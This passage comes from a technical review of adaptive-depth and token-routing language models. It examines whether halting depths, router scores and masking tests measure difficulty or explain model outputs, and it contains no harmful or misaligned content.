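| Items newly ready to be listed | −0.079 | −0.286 |

The step-by-step version uses about 0.3 more repeats for each extra level of the search, while the early version's depth hardly changes. Moosa and colleagues conclude that early decisions rely on the structure of the graph and step-by-step decisions follow the algorithm's progress. This is plausible because the early version has to choose a depth before the repeated block runs. But the step-by-step version responds to structure at least as strongly, so it seems to use both kinds of information.

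The features also overlap substantially. In a version of the analysis that treats the effect of graph size as linear, the features together explain 70 percent of the variation in the step-by-step version's depth. Removing each one separately lowers this by amounts that add up to only 20 points, and the regression can't assign the other 50 to any single feature. The team also didn't change anything inside the model, so the fit doesn't prove that it runs a depth-first search.

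One result suggests that an allocation record could help researchers decide where to look for intermediate results. In the expression "+ × 3 4 − 9 2", the model has read all of 3 × 4 by the time it reaches the minus sign. The early version used the most depth on operators that, like this one, come right after a completed part of the expression, and about 0.6 more repeats for each operation in that part. It therefore seems to evaluate parts of an expression while still reading it. Researchers could confirm this by checking whether the state at the minus sign contains the value 12 and whether the final answer depends on it.

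Depth also changed during training. Both versions first increased it, often close to the maximum, and learned the easier problems before the harder ones. They then reduced depth while keeping their accuracy. A measurement from the middle of training would therefore show far more computation than the finished model uses on the same problems.

### Where depth and accuracy come apart

The training data for the algorithm tasks left out some input sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at those sizes, even at ones between sizes the model had trained on. The models still ran more steps on larger inputs, but the extra steps didn't solve the problems.

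Moosa and colleagues also added both kinds of gate to a Llama-based model that normally runs eight repeats, and trained it further on about five billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math word problems. Its harder versions, P1 and P2, add one and two clauses to each problem.

| Problems | Accuracy, early | Depth, early | Accuracy, step-by-step | Depth, step-by-step |
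|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| P1 | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| P2 | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

With a fixed depth of eight, accuracy was 46.3, 23.5 and 5.8 percent, so the gates saved computation with little loss of accuracy. But average depth did not indicate that the model would fail nearly all the hardest problems.

These averages cover all the tokens in an answer. If a harder problem needs more lines of written working, but each line is about as hard as before, the average depth per token could stay the same. The result therefore shows that a problem can be harder for people, as measured by its number of clauses, without raising the average. The gates could still respond to differences between tokens.

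Ordinary transformers show a similar lack of response to difficulty. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) estimates how many of a model's layers contribute substantially to its computation. The estimate was about the same for everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

### How the gate shapes what it measures

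A halting gate usually affects training as well as stopping. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, study gates that train with a loss of the form

*L = q₁·L₁ + q₂·L₂ + … + q_T·L_T + penalty*

Here *q_t* is the probability the gate assigns to stopping at step *t*, and *L_t* is the loss of a prediction made from that step's state. The penalty keeps the probabilities close to a chosen distribution. This approach comes from *PonderNet* (2021), which averages the losses of different steps, whereas ACT averages their states.

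Suppose the gate gives a long expression a stopping probability of 0.02 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 5. Training then does little to make the state at step 2 useful for answering, so stopping there would fail. The token's late stop results partly from the gate's weighting and doesn't prove that the expression requires five steps.

To separate the two roles, the team trained models without a gate and gave each step a fixed weight. In the best setting, the weights for the six steps were 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. The gated models used the same distribution in their penalty. After training, the team added a simple stopping rule based on the gap between the scores of the two most likely answers. The table gives the average number of steps each method needed to reach a given accuracy on modular arithmetic, over three training runs.

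| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same step for every expression | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Gap between top two scores | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | The gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate | The gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

The gated models needed at least twice as many steps as the simple rule to get 95 percent of the answers right. Popescu and colleagues then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on states from fixed-weight training but did no better than the original gates on states from joint training, so the main problem was the states that joint training produced.

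The jointly trained gates did stop later on expressions with more operations. Their stopping depths ranked expressions by difficulty reasonably well but were a poor measure of how much computation each one needed.

Difficulty was also visible in the models without a gate. At each step, these models were less certain about expressions with more operations, and the average rank correlation between uncertainty and number of operations was 0.98. A value that high almost certainly compares groups of expressions, so individual ones can still be out of order. Researchers can therefore study difficulty by tracking how a looped model's certainty changes from step to step, even if it runs the same number of steps for every input.

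### Ouro

Ouro is a family of released looped language models that run up to four loops. Their gate first trains with the rest of the model. It then trains alone, with the other parameters frozen, to predict whether one more loop would lower the loss. This makes it a more direct measure of the benefit of extra computation.

This gate did about as well overall as simple rules that stop when the model is confident or when its state has almost stopped changing. Popescu and colleagues made twelve comparisons, using models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. The gate did both in two. Most of the differences in accuracy were under one point, and the comparison favors the rules because the team could pick the best of several for each benchmark.

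Ouro's gate does respond to something useful. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested it on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems. At every average depth tested, varying the depth gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. The same was true of Huginn, which has no trained gate and stops processing a token when its prediction settles.

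Average depth is also an unreliable measure of difficulty across these benchmarks, because Popescu and colleagues chose the gate's stopping threshold separately for each one. This suits a comparison of stopping rules, but it puts the average depths of different benchmarks on different scales. For example, the gate in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model used an average of 3.68 loops on ARC-Easy and 3.38 on ARC-Challenge, even though accuracy was higher on ARC-Easy (87.2 percent) than on ARC-Challenge (66.6 percent).

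### Predicted steps and actual steps

Even for one token with a fixed threshold, "depth" can refer to more than one number. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a token whose gate puts 33 percent of the stopping probability on step 1, 15 percent on step 2 and smaller amounts on later steps, with 18 percent left for step 8. The average stopping step is 3.7. But a common rule stops a token only when the cumulative probability reaches 90 percent, which happens here at step 8.

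This case was typical in their trained models. One group of gates learned from a blend of the states at all steps, as in ACT. In the model with 370 million parameters, these gates predicted an average of 3.74 steps, but the model ran an average of 7.76 out of a possible 8. Printing the predicted depths would show large differences between tokens that actually received almost the same computation.

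When Wu and colleagues instead scored the prediction at every step and strongly penalized late stops, the gates predicted 4.07 steps. With a threshold of 30 percent, the model ran 2.83 steps. Processing 32 sequences together raised the number of steps run to 4.40, because the whole batch has to keep running until its slowest token finishes. Records of how computation is allocated should therefore include which of these numbers was measured and which threshold was used.

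Graves noticed a more extreme version of this in 2016. When training penalized the expected number of steps, networks put nearly all the halting probability on the first step but kept computing. They made the last state so large that it dominated the weighted average despite its tiny weight. Someone looking only at the halting probabilities would have thought the networks decided after one step.

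### Does uneven allocation beat even allocation?

If gates give more steps to the tokens that benefit from them, a model with a gate should predict better than one that spreads the same computation evenly. *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a looped language model that runs up to four steps. Its gates cut computation by about 10 percent, with little or no increase in loss. Much of the allocation depends on a penalty on the lowest tenth of gate values. Without this penalty, the gates tended to stop either every token or none.

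Song and colleagues compared the learned allocation with two fixed schedules at equal average computation. One processed the same share of tokens at every step, and the other reduced the share geometrically. The learned allocation had the lowest loss, and the constant schedule had the highest. They conclude that the model gives computation to the right tokens. As they describe the setup, however, all three schedules used the gate's values to choose which tokens to stop, and differed only in how many they stopped at each step. The comparison therefore supports the learned timing, but testing the choice of tokens would require stopping equal numbers of tokens at random.

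Song and colleagues also measured the average loss of tokens that stopped at each step. It was highest at step 4, the last step, at about 2.5 nats, and lowest at step 2, at about 1.0. The tokens that stopped at step 1 were therefore not the easiest on average. Some of them may have stopped immediately because they are unpredictable and more steps wouldn't help, like the digits in Graves's ID numbers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

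Logan's experiment compares uneven and even depth more directly. A rule that stopped each token when its prediction settled used 4.94 loops on average and matched the loss of a model that ran eight loops for every token. A linear router trained to predict when tokens would settle needed 7.99 loops. But the fair comparison is with a model that gives every token the same number of loops as the rule's average. At an average of three loops, the stopping rule's loss was 3.231, compared with 3.272 for even depth. At four to seven loops, the two losses were within 0.003 nats.

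Most of the saving thus came from running fewer loops, and choosing the right tokens added little except at low depths. The study used a single training run of a small model. Wu and colleagues also found little room for improvement. Their smallest model was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse when they trained it to run three steps every time instead of eight. A gate has little to learn from when later steps make so little difference on average.

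### When depth is a usable sign of difficulty

The depth at which a model becomes confident indicates a token's difficulty only if training has made the model's early predictions reliable. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests this with questions about facts that models learned in training. Some of the models were trained only on the prediction from the last loop. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, they stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops, which would suggest that nearly all the questions were easy. But they got at most 4 percent of the answers right, compared with almost 80 percent when they ran every loop.

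Training on the prediction from every loop fixed this. With a threshold of 0.99, four-loop models stopped after an average of 1.75 loops on questions they answered correctly at full depth. None of the 35,874 questions they got wrong at full depth reached the threshold, so these all ran to the last loop, and maximum depth was often a sign of failure. This won't hold in general. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) warns that a confident or stable prediction can still be wrong.

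Depth is a reasonable way to rank inputs by difficulty when harder inputs need more sequential steps, the inputs resemble the training data, and one model processes all of them with the same threshold. ANIRA's arithmetic and dependency tasks meet these conditions. Even then, depth only ranks inputs and doesn't measure their difficulty in absolute terms, because a different training method can halve the number of steps for the same problems.

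For ordinary text, researchers can test a gate before relying on the depths it assigns. They can run every token to the maximum depth, measure its loss after each step, and find the step after which the loss stops falling. If the gate's depths track that step among tokens with similar surprisal, they are a fair measure of how much computation the tokens can use in that model. Easy tokens and tokens whose predictions the model can't improve will both still get low depths, so researchers should report each depth with the token's final loss. Average depths are a poor basis for comparing different models, benchmarks with different thresholds, or inputs of sizes that the model hasn't learned to handle.

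## Does a router's choice of tokens explain the model's output?

A router's allocation record lists the tokens that received more computation, but those tokens aren't necessarily the reason for the model's output. If a model answers "no" to a question about a passage, a masking test can check whether the answer depends on them.

### The masking test

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models' decisions, distinguishes explanations that pick the words a person would pick (plausible) from those that pick the words the model relied on (faithful).

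Arthanari and colleagues test for faithfulness in four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer.
2. Rank the tokens by the router's score.
3. Replace the top 20 percent with a placeholder that carries no word, run the model again, and record how far its confidence in the original answer drops.
4. Do the same with the bottom 20 percent, and with five random samples of 20 percent.

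They repeat this on 200 texts. A router passes only if the average drop is largest for its top tokens, smaller for random tokens and smallest for its bottom tokens. Each difference must also be statistically significant (*p* < 0.05) in a paired test, which compares drops on the same text.

In an invented example, the question is "Is the bridge open to cars?" and the passage is "The old bridge closed to cars in 2019 after floods". The passage has ten tokens, so each step hides two.

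| Hidden tokens | Confidence in "no" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "closed", "cars" (top two) | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Random pairs, average of five | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| "The", "in" (bottom two) | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The drops are in the required order, so this text is evidence that the router's choice explains the output. If the router had ranked "old" and "2019" highest and hiding them had caused a drop of only 0.03, the text would be evidence against that. The test can miss words that the model used. If the passage continued "and is still shut", hiding "closed" might change little, because the model could get the same information from "shut".

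### A gate that failed and a gate that passed

Arthanari and colleagues built a model called SEWN to test routing. It has two parallel stacks, a small one with two narrow layers and a large one with four wide layers. The large stack starts with weights from BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once and is often used for classification. A gate gives each token a number *g* between 0 and 1. The small stack receives the token's embedding multiplied by *g*, and the large stack receives it multiplied by 1 − *g*.

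One version of the gate started with a list of function words, such as "the" and "of", and a bias toward sending them to the stack that uses less computation. The other, a contextual gate, had no list and learned its routing entirely from training. The team tested both on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and on SWAG, in which a model picks the most likely of four continuations.

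| Gate | Task | Accuracy | Drop, top tokens | Drop, bottom tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | BoolQ | 68.85% | 0.115 | 0.122 | Fails |
| Contextual | BoolQ | 69.20% | 0.123 | 0.010 | Passes |
| Word list | SWAG | 63.66% | 0.173 | 0.061 | Top no better than random |
| Contextual | SWAG | 63.80% | 0.394 | 0.060 | Passes |

On BoolQ, the tokens that the word-list gate ranked highest mattered no more to the answer than those it ranked lowest. Accuracy did not reveal this. A model with the gate fixed at 0.5 for every token scored 68.76 percent, so answering the questions hardly required the gate, and training probably provided little signal for correcting a poor ranking.

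Both stacks process every token in these versions, so the gate only changes how strongly each token enters them. A sparse version does save computation, because only the *k* highest-ranked tokens enter the expensive stack. It separated top from bottom tokens on BoolQ at every *k* from 48 to 128, though at 128 the router leaves out only about 3 tokens of a typical 131-token passage.

Removing the word list didn't fix the problem everywhere. When the team took the compute-heavy stack from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, both gates separated top from bottom tokens on SWAG but not on BoolQ. RoBERTa's tokenizer turns the same function words into 839 vocabulary entries instead of 269, so the team tried lists of several sizes and a list of 839 random entries. Every version failed on BoolQ, including the one with no list, and the team couldn't explain why.

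Without the low-compute stack, the contextual gate again failed to separate the tokens that mattered most to the output from those that mattered least. The drops on BoolQ were 0.073 for top tokens and 0.052 for bottom tokens, which is not a significant difference. The team then trained this one-stack model to copy both the answers and the gate scores of the two-stack model. The drops changed to 0.099 and 0.022, while accuracy rose only from 68.33 to 68.95 percent. Designers can apparently train for a faithful ranking separately, and can lose it without noticing if they track only accuracy.

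### Does the explanation come from the routing?

In the sparse version, tokens that the gate rejects never enter the compute-heavy stack, so hiding them can't do much harm, and any selection of tokens might pass the test. The team checked this on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, by changing how the model ranks tokens.

| Source of the ranking | Accuracy | Drop, top tokens | Drop, bottom tokens |
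|---|---|---|---|
| SEWN's learned gate | 82.66% | 0.328 | 0.006 |
| Random choice | 80.09% | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Attention in a separate BERT | 83.12% | 0.279 | 0.067 |
| Mixture-of-Depths router | 83.24% | 0.124 | 0.052 |

Random selection lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, but the difference between top and bottom tokens was no longer significant (*p* = 0.45). The team concludes that the learned ranking, rather than the bottleneck, produces the effect.

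This control is weaker than it looks, because the random version draws new tokens every time the model runs. Its "top" and "bottom" tokens are both random samples, so the test is nearly certain to find no difference between them. A better control would give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random score. The model would learn to work with whatever tokens that ranking let through, and might come to depend on them. If this arbitrary ranking passed the test, the gate's scores would still correctly identify which tokens matter to this model, but those tokens would matter because the gate had let them in. The team attributes the failure of random selection to the lack of a stable rule, which is consistent with this concern.

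The small loss of accuracy also contrasts with Raposo and colleagues' finding that random routing drastically harmed language modeling. A language model has to predict every token, whereas SEWN gives one answer for a whole text. SEWN's low-compute stack also still processes every token, and medical abstracts often repeat the evidence.

The most damaging result for the interpretability claim comes from a model without any routing. Arthanari and colleagues took an ordinary BERT and ranked tokens by the attention they received in the last layer from the position that BERT uses for classification. Hiding the top tokens lowered confidence by 0.294, more than the 0.228 for SEWN's contextual gate and not far below the 0.328 for its sparse version. These scores cost almost nothing to compute. The team had expected the gate to offer something that ordinary models couldn't, and withdrew that claim.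 (Integrated gradients, a standard method that estimates each token's effect from the slope of the output, scored 0.231 at about 46 times the cost of a normal run.)

Speed is a better argument for the sparse model, which ran 6.4 times as fast as BERT on PubMedQA with accuracy about five points lower. SEWN was 2.2 times as fast before it dropped any tokens, so token selection accounts for a factor of about 2.9. On RACE, the reading exams, the sparse model's accuracy was 43 percent, compared with 66 percent for BERT.

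For the last row of the table, the team added Mixture-of-Depths routing to a 12-layer BERT. Six layers processed only the half of the tokens with the highest router scores. Hiding the top-scoring tokens caused a drop of 0.124, clearly more than the 0.049 for random tokens. Hiding the lowest-scoring tokens should have caused a smaller drop than hiding random ones, but the drop was 0.052, so the router failed the test by 0.003.

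That verdict seems too harsh. The paper calls the full ordering an "updated" criterion, and its tables for SEWN's gates omit the *p*-value for random against bottom tokens. Mixture-of-Depths also passes on the comparisons those tables include. A simple explanation for its weak separation is that a token that skips all six routed layers still goes through the other six, where it can affect the answer. So the masking test partly measures how completely a design cuts off the tokens it rejects.

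### How much does passing the test prove?

These models all have roughly 55 to 110 million parameters, and they classify texts or choose between answers. Each test used 200 examples. The team did not correct for the many comparisons it made, but most of the effects are too large for that to matter. The results may not hold for a model with billions of parameters that generates text.

Hiding words can also make a model's output worse simply because the model wasn't trained on such input. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way and then masked every token. With no words left, the models did worse than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Masking random portions of the text in half of the training examples solved the problem without lowering accuracy on unmasked text.

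SEWN's training doesn't include such masking. This probably does limited damage to the test, because the test hides only a fifth of the tokens and compares sets of equal size. The problem also seemed mild on BoolQ in the RoBERTa experiments, perhaps because training on such a small dataset preserves some of what the model originally learned about the placeholder. Still, adding masked examples to the training would be an easy improvement.

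A large drop in confidence proves little without the comparison to random tokens. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gave a model an added algorithm that detects masked input and changes the model's response to it. On BoolQ, the drop in confidence for tokens that attention marked as important rose from 0.05 to 0.59, while the model's task score stayed the same. With the same algorithm, the drop for randomly chosen tokens was 0.65. A test that requires top tokens to cause a larger drop than random ones would detect this manipulation.

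A harder problem is that a router can pass on an answer instead of evidence. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when a selector trains together with the model that uses its selection, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of a single feature. For example, a router could work out the answer itself, then let through a comma for "yes" and a full stop for "no". The rest of the model would only have to check which one it received. Hiding the comma could change the output, so the router might pass the masking test even though commas have nothing to do with the question.

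SEWN's gate has limited ability to encode the answer in its choice of tokens, because it is a small network that scores tokens before the main layers have processed the text. A router halfway up a Mixture-of-Depths model is more able to do so, since it scores hidden states that already combine information from many tokens. Researchers could test for this by training a classifier to predict the model's answers from the positions of the selected tokens alone. If the classifier does well, the router is probably doing more than choosing evidence.

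### Router scores and importance in images

An earlier study, *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing* (Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), compared router scores with token importance more directly, but on images. Its models cut a picture into small squares and treat each square as a token. The study measured each token's importance by leaving it out and recording the change in the model's loss, then correlated this with the router's scores in each layer.

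The scores of standard Mixture-of-Depths routers were sometimes negatively correlated with importance, so the router tended to give higher scores to squares that mattered less. In some layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, with *p*-values above 0.5. The team's alternative, A-MoD, has no separate router. It scores a token by the average attention the token receives from all tokens in the previous layer, and these scores correlated strongly with importance.

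The difference in accuracy was much smaller. With half the tokens processed in each routed layer, A-MoD beat the standard router by 0.8 to 2.0 points on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. A model can classify well even when its router's scores barely indicate which tokens matter, as was also the case with SEWN on BoolQ.

The comparison may be unfair to the standard router, because the paper describes removing tokens from the original model without routing. A routed model could depend on different squares, and its router might rank those correctly. The attention scores have an advantage because they come from a mechanism the original model already had, while the standard routers had to learn from scratch during fine-tuning. Attention is not always a good guide to importance, though, because in larger models it tends to concentrate on a single square.

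We also have less reason to expect a router's score to measure importance in a language model. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues report that the tokens that go through more blocks tend to be those where the model is less certain about what comes next. The word after "the" can be hard to predict, for example, even when the rest of the text doesn't depend on "the".

A router's choices also depend on how much computation is available. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each request has a budget, the average share of layers that its tokens should run. A token at the same position in the same text can run a layer at a lower budget and skip that layer at a higher one. The router therefore isn't simply ranking tokens by importance, because a larger budget would then only add layers. AVERT also runs every layer on the user's prompt and routes only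 the tokens it generates, so the record of which layers ran can't show which words of a question influenced the answer.

### Routing weight and causal effect

Javadov studied models that mix the outputs of earlier layers, so they route between layers rather than token positions. The study is still relevant to token routers because Javadov tested whether a large routing weight indicates a large effect.

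The model trained with routing received a short list of keys and values, then a key, and had to pick the matching value from four options. Javadov removed one source from the mix, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer across 200 examples.

| Source | Weight in feed-forward sublayers | Cost of removal | Weight in attention sublayers | Cost of removal |
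|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Original token embeddings | 0.228 | 6.38 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.085 | 0.06 | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 | 0.368 | 1.89 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the current state has by far the largest weight, but removing the token embeddings does much more damage than removing the current state. If the damage is measured in natural logarithms, the correct answer typically becomes about 3.5 times less likely without the current state and about 590 times less likely without the embeddings. The embeddings have nearly the same weight in the attention sublayers as in the feed-forward sublayers, but removing them from the attention sublayers does almost no damage.

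A source's weight doesn't show whether the model can get the same information elsewhere, so a source with a small weight may have a larger effect than one with a large weight. The weights in the table are also averages over all layers, although the whole effect of the embeddings came from the first third. They were measured only at the last token of correctly answered examples, whereas Javadov's interventions covered all tokens. Weights from the early layers alone, measured at every position, might match the effects better.

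Javadov concludes that visible routing is "necessary but not sufficient" for explaining a model's mechanism. The evidence for "not sufficient" is good, at least in this model, because only the interventions showed which source mattered most.

Visible routing weights are necessary only for reading the routing directly instead of inferring it. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim. Both models in the study had visible weights, so the study couldn't show what happens without them. Researchers can also intervene on hidden states in an ordinary transformer, and plain attention scores in BERT passed the masking test.

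In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of about 60 experts per layer. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they compared the damage to the next prediction from removing the active expert with the highest routing weight with the damage from removing the one with the lowest. Removing the higher-weighted expert reliably did more damage in only one of the 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE, and the effect there was small.

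Part of the reason is redundancy among the experts. In the first ten of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, so no ranking could separate important experts from unimportant ones very well. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats.

These results make it likely that the gap between weight and effect will also appear in token routers, though its size may differ. A token router's record is more reliable for ruling out pathways than for finding the important ones. A weight of 0.1 leaves a pathway open, whereas a token that skips a Mixture-of-Depths block gets no update from it, and later tokens can't attend to it there. An analyst searching for where a model combines two words can therefore rule out every block that the position in question skipped.

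### Can people explain the router's decisions?

Even if a router's choices track what matters, they still need to be explained. The most thorough attempt, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), examines how routers choose experts. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that best predict when a router selects a given expert. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router picks the expert and some where it doesn't. A language model uses these passages to write a description of the expert, and a second language model uses the description to predict whether the expert is active in new passages.

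The team scores these predictions with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The descriptions are clearly better than token lists, which barely beat a constant guess, but the descriptions are still far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, predictions that an expert was active were right less than half the time.

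One reason for the difficulty is that experts don't have a single subject. One expert's description covers both instructions for the C programming language and "spices and herbs". The team took the 20 features that best predicted each expert in gpt-oss-20b and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one if the expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. The team suggests that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere.

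Explaining why a router chose an expert also doesn't show that the choice was good. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared routers' choices with sampled alternatives for the same token, using solutions already known to be correct. The router's choice was usually among the best when the model was confident about the next token, but rarely among the best on harder tokens.

Choosing an expert is also different from choosing an amount of computation. Both of the models that Lasy and colleagues studied give every token the same number of experts, so even a perfect explanation of the router would reveal nothing about uneven computation. (In LongCat-Flash, where some experts do nothing, the two choices overlap.)

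Much less is known about routers that set the amount of computation. *LRCC* (2026) partly describes how its routers choose, for each token in Llama-2-7B, between versions of a layer that use more or less computation. Tokens without any letters or digits went through the versions that use less computation more often. This tendency isn't enough to predict how a particular word will be routed.

In *LayerRoute*, Sikdar (2026) looked for a fuller explanation and didn't find one. LayerRoute adds a router to each layer of a half-billion-parameter model, and each router decides once per input whether its layer runs. The training data mixed tool calls with reasoning problems. The model's hidden states clearly distinguished the two, but the routers' decisions did not follow that distinction. They correlated more with input length, which also differed between the two kinds of text.

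The router's decisions may not have varied much, which would leave little to explain. Sikdar shows that the input-dependent part of the router changed the decision in a median of 93 percent of cases in the skippable layers, compared with a router that ignored the input. But a rate that high could also mean that this part pushed nearly every input toward the same decision. The model ran only 4 percent faster on average, although nine of its 24 layers were skippable, which suggests that those layers usually ran. Counting how often each layer ran, and on which inputs, would show whether the decisions varied.

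The method of Lasy and colleagues should carry over to Mixture-of-Depths, whose routers are simple to take apart because the score *r* is just the dot product of a learned vector *w* and the token's vector *x*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites *x* as approximately *b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*, where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is the direction of a feature and each *a* is how active the feature is. The score is then approximately

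*r ≈ w·b + a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + …*

so each feature makes its own contribution. Suppose that the constant part contributes 0.5 to the score of "not". A feature for negation adds 0.2 and a feature for short function words subtracts 1.2, for a total of −0.5. If the lowest score that gets into the block is 0.3, "not" misses out because the router treats it as a function word, despite the small bonus for negation. A researcher could check this by removing the function-word feature from the vector that the router scores, which should raise the score to 0.7 and send "not" through the block. Comparing the model's answers before and after would then show whether the extra processing made any difference to the output.

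## Are the internal states of these models easier or harder to read?

Boundaries, halting depths and router scores show where a model computes, and its hidden states hold the results. Uneven computation changes those states. A fair comparison is with those of an ordinary transformer given the same text, because ordinary transformers already treat some boundaries differently from other positions.

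### Boundaries in ordinary transformers

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured how the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open-weight transformer, changed around the ends of sentences in English stories.

| Measure | What it captures | Around the end of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | How unexpected a word is | Peaks on the first word of the next sentence |
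| Update | One minus the cosine between neighboring words' states | Peaks on the first word of the next sentence |
| Local dimensionality | Roughly, the number of independent directions in which similar states differ | Peaks on the last word |
| Trajectory curvature | How sharply the path of states turns at a word | Lowest on the last word |
| Layer curvature | How sharply one word's state turns from layer to layer | Drops on the last word |

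The team then tested whether sentence ends matter beyond three graded properties of each word: how many grammatical relations are still open, how much processing it takes to complete relations at that word, and how little the word resembles the four before it. Knowing that a word ended a sentence barely helped predict surprisal or the size of the update, but it helped much more with dimensionality and curvature. The hidden states seem to mark sentence ends in a way that surprisal doesn't. However, boundary rules in merging models often can't distinguish the end of a unit from a place where the text is hard to predict.

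Punctuation may explain part of the result. The model read the full stops, and the team averaged each full stop's state into that of the word before it. Averaging alone can lower trajectory curvature, which is one minus the cosine between the step into a word and the step out of it. If neighboring states were unrelated vectors of equal length, curvature would be about 1.5 at every word. Averaging two such vectors halves the squared length, which lowers the curvature there to about 1.33. Words before commas go through the same averaging, so comparing them with sentence ends would show how much of the effect averaging does not explain. The study also covers only one model and one kind of text.

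*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports causal evidence from a different kind of boundary, the line break in a rhyming couplet. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit" instead.

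If ordinary transformers already gather information at sentence ends and line breaks, a merging model that places boundaries there may only mark where that information already is. The boundaries would help an analyst choose which positions to inspect, but the information might be just as readable at those positions in an ordinary transformer. To show that merging itself makes the states easier to read, researchers would have to recover the same facts more accurately from segment vectors than from an ordinary transformer's states averaged over the same tokens.

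### Reading whole passages at once

Averages over many tokens can be easier to interpret than single-token states, even in a model that never merges tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both. They were concerned that token-level autoencoders use many of their limited active features on wording and formatting. A feature that seems to detect a change of plan in a chain of reasoning may really detect the word "wait". It would then respond to a request to wait by the door and miss a change of plan expressed without that word.

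All the autoencoders in the comparison read layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which gives each token its own vector. Each has a dictionary of 65,536 features and uses about 128 at a time. Two baselines encode individual tokens: BatchTopK, a standard design, and Temporal, which also encourages neighboring tokens to share features. The new versions encode the average state of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. (The paper calls these passages chunks, but they are far longer than the chunks in H-Net.)

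- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs the average that it receives as input.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average of a neighboring passage from the same document. The language model processes the two passages separately, so the autoencoder has to rely on what they have in common, such as their subject.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both.

| Test | Token-level | Passage-level |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a concept and not just to wording or format | 17.2% (BatchTopK) | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
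| Matching passage ranked in the top five of 749 | 64.1% (Temporal) | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Backtracking detected after removal of cue words | under 5% (both) | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Nearest documents from the same scientific field | 67.8% (Temporal) | 70.6% (Cross-Chunk) |

In the first test, a judge who didn't know the method looked at ten passages that strongly activated a feature. The feature passed if one concept explained at least six of them and no simple rule about wording or formatting was enough to explain them. In the second test, the matching passage came from the same document as the query but shared few words with it, and random guessing would succeed 0.7 percent of the time.

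More training data can't explain the advantage. All versions used the same billion tokens, but averaging turned these into about five million vectors, roughly 200 times fewer than the token-level versions trained on. But averaging alone didn't always help. Mean-Chunk scored 66.6 percent on the last test, slightly below both baselines, and Temporal was best at detecting reasoning when the usual cue words were present.

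The comparison also favors passage-level autoencoders in some ways. For retrieval, the team averaged the token-level features over each passage, although the token-level autoencoders were trained to describe single tokens. A passage-level autoencoder also uses only about 128 features to describe a whole passage, while a token-level one uses about 128 for every token, or about 16,000 feature activations for a passage of 128 tokens. The shorter description is easier to read, but it probably omits details such as which of two people signed a contract.

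Wang and colleagues also tested features by adding their directions to the model's hidden states while it generated text. Mean-Chunk features were the best at steering the text toward the intended concepts. Each feature's score is the highest it reached across several intervention strengths, which inflates the scores for all the methods, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

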